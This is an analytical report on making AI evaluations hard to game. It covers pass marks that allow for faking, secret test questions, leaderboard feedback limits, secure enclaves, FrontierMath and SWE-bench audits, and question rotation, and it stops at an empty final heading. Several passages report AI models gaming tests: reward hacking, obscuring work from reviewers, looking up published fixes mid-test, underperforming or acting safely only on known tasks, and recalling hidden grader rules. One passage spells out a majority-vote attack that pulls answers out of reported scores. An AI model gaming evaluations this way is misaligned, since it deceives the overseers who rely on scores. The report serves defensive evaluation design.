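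In a school test, the topics are like the miles of road, and learning a topic is like obeying the speed limit. Lazear concluded that announcing the exact requirements is best for students who find learning hard, because otherwise they may give up on the whole syllabus. A vaguer standard works better for stronger students, who will prepare for everything that might come up.

Whether an evaluator should announce its tests or keep them secret depends on how much the developer loses by failing. Suppose an evaluator can test for 20 of 200 known hazards, and each hazard costs the developer $500,000 to fix. If the evaluator keeps its choice secret, the developer will fix all 200 only if each failure costs it more than $5 million. If the evaluator announces the 20, a cost of more than $500,000 per failure is enough to get those fixed, but the other 180 remain. A fine of $1 million per failure therefore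 works only if the test is announced. If any failure blocks a $1 billion release, the developer has ample reason to fix all 200 hazards, so secrecy is better.

Crackdowns are a compromise between the two. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005), in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, showed that police who want to minimise crime may do best with occasional periods of intense surveillance. On Lazear's road with a $50 fine, patrolling 40 miles on half the days and none on the rest would raise the expected fine on patrol days to $20. If drivers knew which days were patrol days, they would slow down on the whole road half the time.

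Lazear assumes that a student who prepares for an announced topic learns it. An AI developer told the exact questions could train its model on the answers without removing the hazard. An evaluator with weak penalties should therefore announce the hazards it will test and keep the questions secret.

### A pass mark that allows for faking

Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, studied what a tester can do when the tested party can make its product look better than it is. Their leading example is the defeat device, which detects an emissions test and reduces a car's emissions only during the test. In the model, a product's true quality is positive if it meets the standard and negative if it doesn't. The producer can make the product appear better, at a cost that rises with the gap between apparent and true quality. The tester commits to a rule that turns apparent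 quality into a pass or a fail, and an approver acts on the result.

The best rule sets the pass mark higher than the standard that products are meant to meet. If the two were equal, makers of products just below the standard could easily fake the difference. With a higher pass mark, makers of good products that fall short of it fake their way up, while makers of bad products would have to fake too much for it to be worthwhile. Perez-Richet and Skreta call the first kind of faking productive, because it gets the right products approved.

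Their numerical illustration spreads quality evenly between −3 and 2, with the standard at zero. Faking an improvement of size d costs γd/(1 + d), as a fraction of what a pass is worth. The optimal rule then gives these results:

| Cost level γ | Pass mark | Products that meet the standard pass | Products just below it pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 1.3 | 2 | 100% | 13% |
| 1 | 2 | 80% | 13% |

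At the middle cost level, even the highest possible pass mark doesn't deter all makers of bad products from faking. The tester therefore passes some bad products at random, so that their makers gain nothing by faking. At the lowest level, the tester also has to fail some good products, since a guaranteed pass would tempt the makers of even the worst products to fake. When faking is free and undetectable, no test provides any information, and the approver has to decide from what it already knew.

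The design rule is to set the pass mark far enough above the true standard that faking the difference costs as much as the pass is worth. At $20 million for a pass worth $1 billion, gaming is much too cheap for a higher pass mark to work by itself. But Perez-Richet and Skreta include expected fines and reputational damage in the cost of faking, so better detection and larger penalties can raise that cost enough.

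A higher pass mark also deters gaming only if faking a large gain costs more than faking a small one. This holds when a developer picks the best of many versions, because each additional point takes more versions than the last. But a developer that trains on leaked answers can gain 50 points for about the same cost as five, so a higher pass mark then mainly hurts honest developers near the standard. Even where the rule works perfectly, it can be wasteful. In one of the paper's examples, a producer may spend more than half of its potential gain on faking.

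The approver does much better if it can see how much faking the producer does and the test has a middle grade between pass and fail. The tester can set the middle grade so that an approver who sees no faking is just willing to accept it. Any faking on bad products then makes that grade less trustworthy, and the approver starts to reject it. The producer loses its borderline approvals, which penalizes the faking. With only two quality levels, the best such test gives the approver at least half the benefit of full information, even if faking is free. A three-grade version achieves at least 80% of what the best test does. These results assume perfect detection of faking. Perez-Richet and Skreta expect the method to work with imperfect detection too, but do not prove it. An evaluator can apply the idea by publishing the signs of gaming it found beside the score, or by lowering the grade itself.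 An evaluator that can credibly promise to reject every product whenever it sees faking can approve exactly the right ones.

### Gaming a test and degrading it

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* applies the multitask model to an AI system in training. The system divides limited effort among N qualities, of which the evaluation measures only K. It behaves as if each measured quality had the weight λr + (1 − λ)w and each unmeasured one had the weight (1 − λ)w. Here w is the quality's true value, r is the reward the evaluation attaches to it, and λ is how strongly the evaluation influences the system's behaviour. Given diminishing returns to effort, the paper proves that the system never puts more than the ideal effort into an unmeasured quality, and puts in less whenever every quality receives some effort. The total value is always below the ideal. The proof is sound,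 but it assumes that the system's behaviour follows these weights.

A measured quality can receive too little effort even when its reward exceeds its true value, contrary to a corollary that says it will always receive too much. In an example with three equally valuable qualities, w = 1, λ = ½ and returns grow with the square root of effort. If the evaluation rewards the first at 5 and the second at 2, and ignores the third, their shares of the effort are 78%, 20% and 2%. The second receives less than its ideal third, although the evaluation rewards it at twice its true value. To predict which qualities will be neglected, a designer therefore has to compare the rewards with one another as well as with the true values.

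The paper's second proposition concerns agents that use tools. It assumes that every tool adds a quality to check and that a fixed fraction of pairs of tools each add another. If every pair does, 10 tools create at least 55 qualities and 100 tools at least 5,050. An evaluator that can check five qualities per tool would cover at most 91% of them with 10 tools and 10% with 100. The paper proves that coverage falls towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows at least with the square of the number of tools. It also claims that distortion grows as coverage falls, but the only support it cites is its first proposition, which shows only that some distortion exists. Many of the unchecked combinations might matter very little. The practical lesson for a designer is to reassess an evaluation's coverage whenever a developer gives its system new tools.

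All of this concerns a fixed test, which the paper calls the Goodhart regime. In its Campbell regime, named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, the system spends some of its effort making its work harder to assess. For example, an agent might write a program so intricate that reviewers miss its faults. This part of the model doesn't cover breaking into the evaluator's software, which is a different kind of attack.

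The paper conjectures that above some capability threshold, a system switches to the Campbell regime, where it gains less from extra honest effort than from extra obscurity. It also conjectures a "capability trap", a range in which a more capable system produces worse results for its owner. It proves neither conjecture and acknowledges that a step in the argument for the threshold is unverified. The distinction is useful even without a proof, because measuring more qualities may do little against a system that makes its work hard to assess. An evaluator could instead require work that reviewers can check, and count anything they cannot follow as a failure.

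### From schools and firms to AI developers

Schools respond to tests in ways that resemble the gaming of AI evaluations. *Testing, Crime and Punishment* (Figlio, 2005) examined 41,803 incidents in which schools suspended two students. Schools punished low-scoring students more harshly than high-scoring ones throughout the year, but the gap grew substantially around the time of the tests, and only in the grades that took them. Using suspensions to keep weak students away on test day resembles a developer's choice of which version to submit. Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve* reports Jacob and Levitt's finding that stronger incentives for high scores make teachers more likely to cheat outright, which they did by changing answer sheets and obtaining exams in advance. Both findings support the common prediction that raising the stakes of a test raises the return to gaming it.

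The numbers transfer less well to AI. Figlio could detect a pattern because he had thousands of incidents to compare, whereas only a handful of companies build frontier models, each with a few major releases a year. A regulator therefore cannot estimate p precisely from experience, and the methods of gaming may have changed by the time it has enough cases. It would be safer for the regulator to set penalties that would still deter gaming if the detection rate were half what it expects. In the $1 billion example, a regulator that expects to catch 40% of gaming would need a penalty of $3.9 billion instead of $1.45 billion.

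Unlike the bonus in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, which pays for every additional point, a gate rewards a developer only for reaching the pass mark. A developer whose model will clearly pass has no reason to neglect other qualities for a higher score, unless it wants to advertise the score. The distortion is greatest for models close to the mark, which are also the ones that a little gaming can push over it.

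The economic models also include only one tested party, so they leave out gaming by the AI system itself. A penalty can influence that gaming only through how the developer trains and checks the system. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) therefore treats the AI system as a separate player with its own preferences about what happens after deployment.

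## Keeping test questions secret and limiting how often they are used

An evaluator should keep its test questions secret, even if it announces which hazards it will test. If the questions are kept from the developer, as in a held-out test set, the developer cannot train a model on them or use them to choose between versions. OpenAI advises evaluators to prefer private or newly written tasks. But every score a developer receives contains some information about the answers, so it can learn about a secret test without seeing any of the questions, and the evaluator has to control the scores as well.

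### Setting up the test

The evaluator should write the questions itself or pay independent experts to write them, and it should own them. It should forbid the writers from testing drafts on a commercial chatbot, since that sends the questions to the chatbot's developer. It can then randomly divide the finished questions into a small public sample that shows the format, a feedback set for scoring trial versions, and a final set for the decision. Random division makes the sets about equally hard, so a much higher score on one set than on another suggests gaming.

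The evaluator should store the questions where no developer can access them, record who opens them, and run the test itself. Contestants have tried to obtain hidden data before. Vice's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal* reports that Kaggle, a Google subsidiary that hosts machine-learning competitions, disqualified the winner of a pet adoption contest for fraudulently obtaining test data.

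The developer should receive only the results it needs. A reasonable allowance might be five rounded scores on the feedback set and one pass-or-fail result on the final set, with no results for individual questions. The limit has to cover the whole company. In 2015, the organisers of ImageNet, a contest in recognising the contents of photographs, barred Baidu for a year after finding that it had used at least 30 accounts to make about 200 submissions in six months. The rules allowed two a week. ImageNet had 100,000 test images, so the best of 200 equally good versions would have scored at most about 0.2 percentage points above its true accuracy. That would still have been useful, because only a few tenths of a point separated the leading teams.

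### What scores reveal about the answers

A developer can gain far more by combining submissions than by picking the best one. Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions and the evaluator reports every score exactly. An attacker who knows nothing about the subject submits 2,500 random answer sheets. Their scores average about 50%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The attacker reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below half, so that a score of 49.6% becomes 50.4%. The sheets are now slightly better than chance. The attacker then answers each question by majority vote among them.

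With n questions, an answer on one of these sheets is right with probability 1/2 + 1/√(2πn), or about 50.4%. Among k = 2,500 sheets, the right answer to a question leads by 20 votes on average, with a standard deviation of √k, or 50 votes. The majority answer is therefore right with probability Φ(√(2k/πn)), or about 65%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The attacker would still score 50% on new questions.

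| Random sheets submitted | Best single sheet | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.3% | 53.2% |
| 500 | 51.5% | 57.1% |
| 2,500 | 51.7% | 65.5% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 78.8% |

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a version of this attack that discards the low-scoring sheets instead of reversing them, which would reach about 61% here. The score depends only on the ratio of submissions to questions, so 100 submissions with reversal would also reach about 65% on a test with 400 questions, a more typical size for an AI evaluation. The attacker doesn't need to see the questions, because each model can compute its "random" answers from the text of each question by a fixed rule, and the final model can apply all the earlier rules and take the vote.

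Few developers would do this deliberately, but a developer that makes many small changes to a model and keeps those that raise the score also accumulates information about the test answers. Rounding the scores helps only if the rounding is coarse. The attack works even when scores are accurate only to within 1/√n, which is one percentage point on this test. Kaggle rounded to five decimal places, which is much finer than that.

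### Reporting only clear improvements

Under Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, the evaluator reports a new score only when a submission beats the developer's previous best by more than a margin chosen in advance, such as one percentage point. The evaluator rounds the new score to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise, the evaluator repeats the old score. In the example above, the best of the 2,500 random sheets scores less than 52%, so only one or two of them would get a new score and the attacker would have almost nothing to combine.

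Blum and Hardt proved that with k submissions and n questions, the Ladder's error in the reported best score is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), however cleverly someone chooses the submissions. The number of submissions therefore matters very little, whereas under exact reporting the majority-vote attack causes an error of the order of √(k/n). But the guarantee is loose. For 10,000 questions and 2,500 submissions, it limits the error to about 17 percentage points with 99% confidence, more than the 15 points the attack gains without any defence. For a million submissions the limit is still only about 19 points, while exact reporting would let the attacker reach nearly 100%. When Blum and Hardt simulated the attack, the Ladder did much better than its guarantee.

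A later version, in *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017), adds randomness and reduces the guaranteed error to the order of 1/n^0.4, so halving the error takes about 5.7 times as many questions rather than eight times as many. The guarantee also assumes that each participant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of questions needed to keep a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, which is another reason to count a company's submissions together.

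Blum and Hardt also offer a variant that sets its own margin with a significance test. This variant has no proven guarantee, and an attacker can exploit it by changing two answers at a time. If both answers were wrong, the score rises by two questions, and the gain passes the significance test because no other answers have changed. On the 10,000-question test, trying 2,500 such changes would raise the score of a sheet of random answers to about 62.5%. An evaluator should therefore fix the margin in advance.

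The Ladder gives honest participants less feedback because it does not report small improvements, even real ones. This seems to have little effect on ranking. When Blum and Hardt applied the self-adjusting variant to 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle contest, the order of the top ten hardly changed.

### Adding noise and a budget

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes the reusable holdout, a method that compares results on data the analyst can see with results on hidden data. In an AI evaluation, the evaluator would score the model on both practice questions and hidden questions. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, which varies slightly at random, the evaluator reports only the practice score, and the developer learns almost nothing about the hidden questions. If they differ by more, the evaluator reports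 the hidden score plus random noise and counts that report toward a fixed limit. Once the limit is reached, the evaluator answers no more requests.

Dwork and colleagues tested the reusable holdout on pure noise. They generated 10,000 visible and 10,000 hidden examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could truly do better than 50%. They kept 500 attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined them into a classifier, which scored over 63% on the ordinary hidden set. The reusable holdout gave a valid estimate. In a second experiment, where 20 of the attributes did carry information about the label, it still let the analyst find a good classifier.

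In theory, the number of requests can grow exponentially with the size of the hidden set, provided that the number of requests that overfit (do much better on the visible data than they should) grows more slowly than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes this cap on overfitting requests as a limitation of the method. In practice, the constants in the theorem are a bigger obstacle. The published theorem requires about 14 million hidden questions to guarantee, with 95% confidence, accuracy within 10 points over 100 requests, of which 10 may overfit. Dwork and colleagues used much weaker settings in their experiment and say the theoretical values are not meant for direct use.

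The method also works better for a scientist trying to avoid self-deception than for a developer trying to pass a required test. Developers would train on the practice questions, so their scores on those would be much higher than their scores on the hidden questions, and every request would therefore use up some of the budget.

Dwork and colleagues' other method, SparseValidate, suits a gate better. It returns only yes or no and caps how often the rarer answer may occur. If the evaluator reports only pass or fail and stops at the first pass, a developer learns only that each earlier submission failed. It could therefore have written down its whole series of submissions in advance, so it cannot use the results to combine submissions as the majority-vote attack does. The developer could still pass by luck because it has several attempts. On a test of 1,000 randomly drawn questions, the chance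 that any of five submissions scores at least five points above its true accuracy is at most 3.4%. This protection disappears if the evaluator reveals which questions the model failed.

*Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) recommends basing the final decision only on questions for which the organiser has never reported a score. Kaggle already does this by using one part of the hidden data for the running leaderboard and another part to decide who wins.

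### How much overfitting occurs

Ordinary reuse of test questions has done less damage than the theory allows. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared running scores with final scores in over one hundred Kaggle competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting (*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*). This may be because, as Blum and Hardt suggest, people in effect apply the Ladder to themselves when they look at a score only to see whether their latest attempt clearly beats their previous best.

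Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11% to 14% on ImageNet and by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark. Later improvements on the old test were larger on the new one, which suggests that the new images were slightly harder. If a decade of reuse had caused the drop, those improvements should have been smaller on the new test. The ranking of models held, but with a fixed pass mark, some models that passed the original test would have failed the new one.

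Language models brought a more serious problem, because their training data can include the test. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a private test with new questions modeled on GSM8K, a public test of school arithmetic. Some families of models did up to 8% worse on the new questions, while the strongest models lost little. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar 2024 rebuild of a public question-answering test. Four statistical checks could not distinguish the new questions from the old ones, yet some of the 20 models scored up to 16 points higher on the public version. Evaluators can make such comparisons more reliable by including models trained before the public test appeared, since those models should do equally well on both versions.

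Recent results vary widely between developers. *GIM* (2026) introduced a test with public and private halves and found a correlation of about 0.97 between scores on the two halves across 47 model configurations, with no sign of inflated public scores. But the test was new, so developers had little time to train on its public half.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found severe contamination in older public tests. The researchers gave four base models (models with only the first, general stage of training) a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing. After answering a programming problem, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next four problems in the test with their official solutions, including a spelling mistake from the original. It reproduced 96% of the HumanEval programming test, 85% of the OpenBookQA science test and 80% of GSM8K. DeepSeek's base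 model reproduced 9% of HumanEval and under 1% of GSM8K.

When the researchers marked every reproduced question as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last of the four models. DeepSeek's model lost only 1.5 points. ERNIE might have solved some of those questions without the leaks, so the detected leaks added at most 16.6 points to its score. Any leaked questions that the model did not reproduce would inflate the score further.

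The same study found signs that even grading rules hidden from a model during a test can reach it beforehand. One task in Terminal-Bench, a test of computer work, asks for a four-part harmony without giving any vocal ranges. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro included all four ranges that the hidden grader checks. While solving tasks normally, it appeared to state hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. An automatic judge made these counts, and they don't show how the model learned the rules.

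On this evidence, keeping the questions out of training data matters more than limiting ordinary feedback. But limits on feedback have little downside, and Kaggle's history is weaker evidence about a developer that can automate thousands of submissions and has a billion-dollar release at stake.

### When the developer hosts the model

A proprietary AI model normally runs on its developer's servers, so an evaluator has to send its secret questions to the company it is testing. After one run, whether the questions stay secret depends on what the company does with its records. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) cites a 2024 analysis that found researchers had exposed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to about 4.7 million benchmark samples by testing the models through OpenAI's chat service.

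The easiest protection to set up is a contract that forbids the developer from storing the questions or training on them. The evaluator can't verify that the developer has complied, and even an honest developer may copy the questions into a training set by accident. To detect a breach, the evaluator could include a few distinctive invented facts among the questions and later test whether new models can reproduce them, but a developer that filters its data carefully might remove these facts and keep the questions.

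A second option is for the evaluator to run the model on its own computers. This is easy with open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that define the trained model) anyone can download. Developers of proprietary models refuse to hand over the weights because they are very valuable and could be dangerous if stolen. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) know of no case in which an outside evaluator received the unencrypted weights of a frontier model to protect a benchmark.

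Secure hardware could keep both secrets. Trask and colleagues use an enclave, a processor that encrypts everything in its memory with keys that the owner of the computer cannot read. The procedure has four main steps:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on the software that will run in the enclave.
2. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software actually loaded, and each party checks it against the agreed version.
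3. The developer sends the weights and the evaluator sends the questions, both encrypted, directly into the enclave.
4. The enclave runs the test, releases the overall scores and shuts down.

Each side may also want to hide some of its code. The enclave then restricts the hidden parts to an approved list of basic operations, none of which can send data out.

Trask and colleagues ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and describe this as the first such test of a proprietary model on a closed benchmark. They put the extra computing at under 5%. An earlier trial with AISI and Anthropic used only the old GPT-2 model and five questions. Many of the researchers work for Google or OpenMined, which makes the software.

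The protection depends on the chip manufacturer and the cloud provider not colluding. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the developer under test, so the evaluator had one fewer independent party to rely on. A neutral cloud provider would be safer. The design also makes cheating by the model harder to find, because nobody can read the record of what the model did if only overall scores leave the enclave. Agents that need the open internet also cannot work in a sealed environment. For these reasons, secure hardware is for now better suited to question-and-answer tests than to tests of agents.

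Secrecy is especially valuable in safety tests. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that a developer who knows the tasks could train its model to underperform on them, or to behave safely only there. Until enclaves can handle large agents, an evaluator could protect the feedback set with a contract, treat those questions as exposed, and reserve secure hardware for the final set.

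### OpenAI and FrontierMath

FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, shows how ownership can undermine a secret test. The research organisation Epoch AI announced it in November 2024, and OpenAI then reported a record score on it for its o3 model. Many of the mathematicians had not known that OpenAI was paying for the problems they wrote.

Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and could see them and their solutions, apart from a planned holdout. Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. According to a reply to the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, OpenAI had promised not to train on the material, but only verbally. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that Epoch AI's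 lead mathematician believed OpenAI's score but could not vouch for it before testing the model on the holdout.

Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. It also planned a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* later reported that OpenAI could see all 290 problems in the three easier tiers and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, the hardest, OpenAI could see 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions, and Epoch AI withheld the other 20 entirely.

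Withholding only the solutions protects a test less as models improve, because a developer can use a strong model to work out the answers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 solved 87% of the corrected problems in the easier tiers. Tier 4, which withholds both the problems and the solutions, is a better example for a gate to follow.

The scores show no clear benefit from OpenAI's access. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the easier-tier problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. The second group has only 53 problems, so the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 15 points, and the result is compatible with no advantage or a large one. On Tier 4, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of the problems OpenAI could see and 50% of those it could not. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* summarised this as "no evidence of over-fitting", but an advantage could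 be hidden if the withheld problems are easier. Epoch AI could check this by testing a rival company's model on both groups, provided it has had access to neither. To get the margin of error on the difference down to 10 points when accuracy is around 50%, a designer needs about 190 questions in each group.

### Checking a secret test

Critics of secret tests object that outsiders cannot check them, and FrontierMath shows that the objection is serious. In June 2026, about a year and a half after the launch, Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that 135 problems were repaired and 12 removed. Scores rose for all models, but their rankings stayed similar. A rule that takes effect at a fixed score would have been affected more than a ranking. If the answer key is wrong for 40% of the questions in a test of dangerous capabilities, a model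 that answers every question correctly scores only 60% and never triggers a threshold of 70%.

An evaluator can keep questions secret from developers and still let others check them. It can give the full set to independent reviewers who have no ties to a developer, pay them for each error they find, and publish a sample, as Epoch AI did with 12 problems. It can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the questions and answer key before the test. When it later retires and releases them, anyone can confirm that it didn't change them after seeing the results. If the evaluator replaces the questions on a schedule, these releases become routine.

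Some tests avoid the problem because they have no stored answers. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection of unsolved problems, a program checks each proposed solution, and Epoch AI has committed to offering access to these programs on equal terms. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 68 problems that were open in August 2026, all written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A developer can study these problems freely, since the only way to score is to solve one. However, a problem can no longer be used once its solution is published, and the approach works only where a program can check the answer, so it could not replace secret questions in a test of whether a model gives dangerous advice or deceives its users.

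## Replacing test questions before they wear out

Even a secret test becomes less useful over time, because some of its questions leak, developers learn what kind of answer scores well, and the best models eventually solve nearly all of it. A rotating test limits these problems by retiring questions on a schedule. The evaluator prepares and checks a new edition in secret, uses it for a fixed period, and then publishes it.

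### Where new questions come from

Evaluators can take new questions from recent contests with little effort. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collected programming problems from three contest websites and labelled each with its release date. An evaluator can then test a model using only problems released after the model's training data ends. DeepSeek's model did much worse on problems released after August 2023, and GPT-4o did much worse on those released from November 2023, its stated training cutoff, so both had probably seen some of the earlier problems in training. Thousands of contestants have already tried such problems, so most are clear and correct. But the evaluator has little control over their difficulty, and they are short puzzles, unlike most of a programmer's work.

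*SWE-rebench* (2025) uses more realistic material. It describes a program that automatically collects repair tasks from public software projects, and its test set has 294 tasks from 169 projects. However, the automatic checks that come with such tasks are often faulty.

Release dates protect a test only if its questions are newer than the models' training data. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, used a version of LiveCodeBench whose newest problems were 17 months old. A developer may also misstate when its training data ends, so a gate should use only questions published after the developer submits its final model.

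Questions generated from templates cost even less. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of about 1,000 questions that includes several template tasks. In one, a program inserts common misspellings into the summary of a new scientific paper, and the model has to correct them. The original summary serves as the answer key. In another, the evaluator can make logic puzzles harder by adding people and clues. But a developer can write a similar program and train on as many examples as it likes, and few users need help with logic puzzles. LiveBench also includes questions based on recent competitions and news. Its maintainers replace about a sixth of the questions each month, favouring the oldest and easiest for removal, and keep the new ones private for a month.

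AI can write more varied questions than a template can, but people still have to check them. *GDPevo* (2026), a paper on a set of automatically generated business tasks, lists recurring problems with leaks, grading and calibration.

The most expensive option is to pay experts to write a large bank of questions and use it a portion at a time. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank of 100 software tasks, 76 of which are kept secret. Thirty-nine engineers contributed, but the final tasks came from only 17. A reviewer had to approve each draft before its author could build the task. The finished grader had to give full marks to the author's solution and none to unchanged code, and a senior engineer then checked the whole task. The tasks resemble real work, with a typical request of about 150 words leading to a change of about 470 lines. Half the tasks start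 from code dated 4 September 2026 or later, and the paper appeared in November, so a set like this may take only a few months to make.

Vrdoljak and colleagues also ran each task five times on Claude Opus 5, which may have revealed the tasks, though not their solutions, to a company that the benchmark ranks. They chose tasks that are hard for current models, but even if none leak, the tasks may become easy for better models before the evaluator uses the last portion.

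### SWE-bench and its successors

SWE-bench tests whether a model can repair real software. Each task describes a fault that programmers have already fixed in a public project, and hidden tests from the original fix are used to check whether the model's repair works. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these tasks, with three people on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Developers soon used it as the standard measure of coding ability.

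The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to early 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that the description didn't mention, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the description left out.

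OpenAI also used GPT-5 to prompt three other models about the tasks, and all three could recall details of some of them. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly from a short hint. Contamination makes faulty tests harder to notice, because a model that has memorized the original fix can supply details the task leaves unstated. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible.

About 82 tasks in the audit were faulty, or 16% of the whole test. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page had estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%. A model that failed all 82 could score at most 84%, but Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard put Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% in September 2026, so it must have passed at least 67 of them. It may have remembered the fixes or worked out the unstated requirements from the surrounding code, and the score doesn't show which.

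OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a test from the data company Scale AI. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) divides 1,865 harder tasks into 731 public ones, 858 kept secret to detect overfitting, and 276 based on private code bought from startups. The public tasks come from projects whose licences discourage companies from training on the code. In February, OpenAI found only rare and mild contamination in this test.

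The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this test too and published the results on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that an automatic filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, or 27.4% of the test. Engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. In one task, the description specified a single space but the hidden test required two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation less than five months after making it.

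Differences in test settings contributed to the 57-point rise. The 23.3% was GPT-5's score in tests by Scale Labs, whereas the 80.3% was Claude Fable 5's score in Anthropic's own set-up, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). Settings can also change a single model's score. GPT-5 scored 25.9% when Deng and colleagues imposed a $2 cost limit, but 41.8% in their main results. Another contributor was that some later models looked up the published fixes during the test. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain put the fixes out of reach, and Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

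Overly strict tests lowered scores by rejecting correct repairs, while lenient ones raised them by accepting incomplete repairs. Fable 5's score of 80.3% means it passed about 587 tasks, but by the engineers' count only 482 were sound, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. The engineers gave lenient tests as the main fault in about 69 tasks, so at least 36 of the broken tasks Fable 5 passed had a different main fault, such as a strict test or a misleading description. It may have passed those by inference, luck, memory or looking up the answer.

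Private code provides the best evidence of real progress because models are unlikely to have seen the fixes. The best score on private tasks rose 34 points, from 17.8% in Deng and colleagues' paper to 51.5% in October 2026, according to Morph, a company that sells AI coding tools. The best score on public tasks under Scale's standard settings rose 38 points, to 61.5%. Most of the improvement under standard settings therefore also appeared on private code, although Scale may have loosened its limits in the meantime.

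Repairing SWE-Bench Pro took a lot of work. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that engineers repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks, leaving 642 in the release. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, had judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The figures differ partly because a task can need repair without being unsolvable.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already switched to another test, DeepSWE, in June. Vrdoljak and colleagues note that four leading models were within 0.9 points of one another on it by November, so it could no longer separate them.

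Developers had relied on both SWE-bench tests for months before OpenAI audited them. An evaluator should audit each edition before using it. The audit should cover tasks that strong models pass as well as those they fail, because lenient tests and memorised answers occur mostly among the passes.

### How often to replace the questions

An evaluator should replace an edition before developers have had time to fit it, meaning to raise their scores on it without making a generally better model. Let F be the number of months this takes, counted from the first time any developer's model receives the questions. If a new edition costs K and the evaluator can spend B a year, the interval T between editions has to satisfy

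12K/B ≤ T < F.

The interval between editions, T, can be shorter than L, the time needed to write and check one, because the evaluator can work on several at once. It needs about L/T editions in preparation at any time.

Suppose an edition has 200 questions, each draft costs $2,000 to write and $1,000 to check, and a quarter of drafts fail the check. The edition then costs about $800,000. If each edition takes six months to prepare and the annual budget is $2.4 million, the evaluator can introduce a new one every four months, with one or two in preparation at any time. This schedule is safe if developers need six months to fit their models to an edition.

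If better tools reduce the fitting time to three months, the evaluator needs more than $3.2 million a year. It could instead cut each edition to fewer than 150 questions, but the 95% margin of error would grow from about 7 points to at least 8. If it can do neither, less should depend on the score.

The fitting time is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. An evaluator could do so by paying an independent team to raise an open-weight model's score on a retired edition and timing the work. A frontier developer has more staff and computing power than such a team, so replacing editions at half the interval the experiment suggests would be prudent.

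Replacing a few questions at a time spreads the work but leaves older questions in use. If a sixth of the questions change each month and developers need three months to fit their models to new ones, about half the test is always old enough to have been fitted. If fitting adds 20 points on those questions, the overall score rises by 10. A gate with rolling replacement should therefore count only questions too new to have been fitted.

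### Comparing scores across editions

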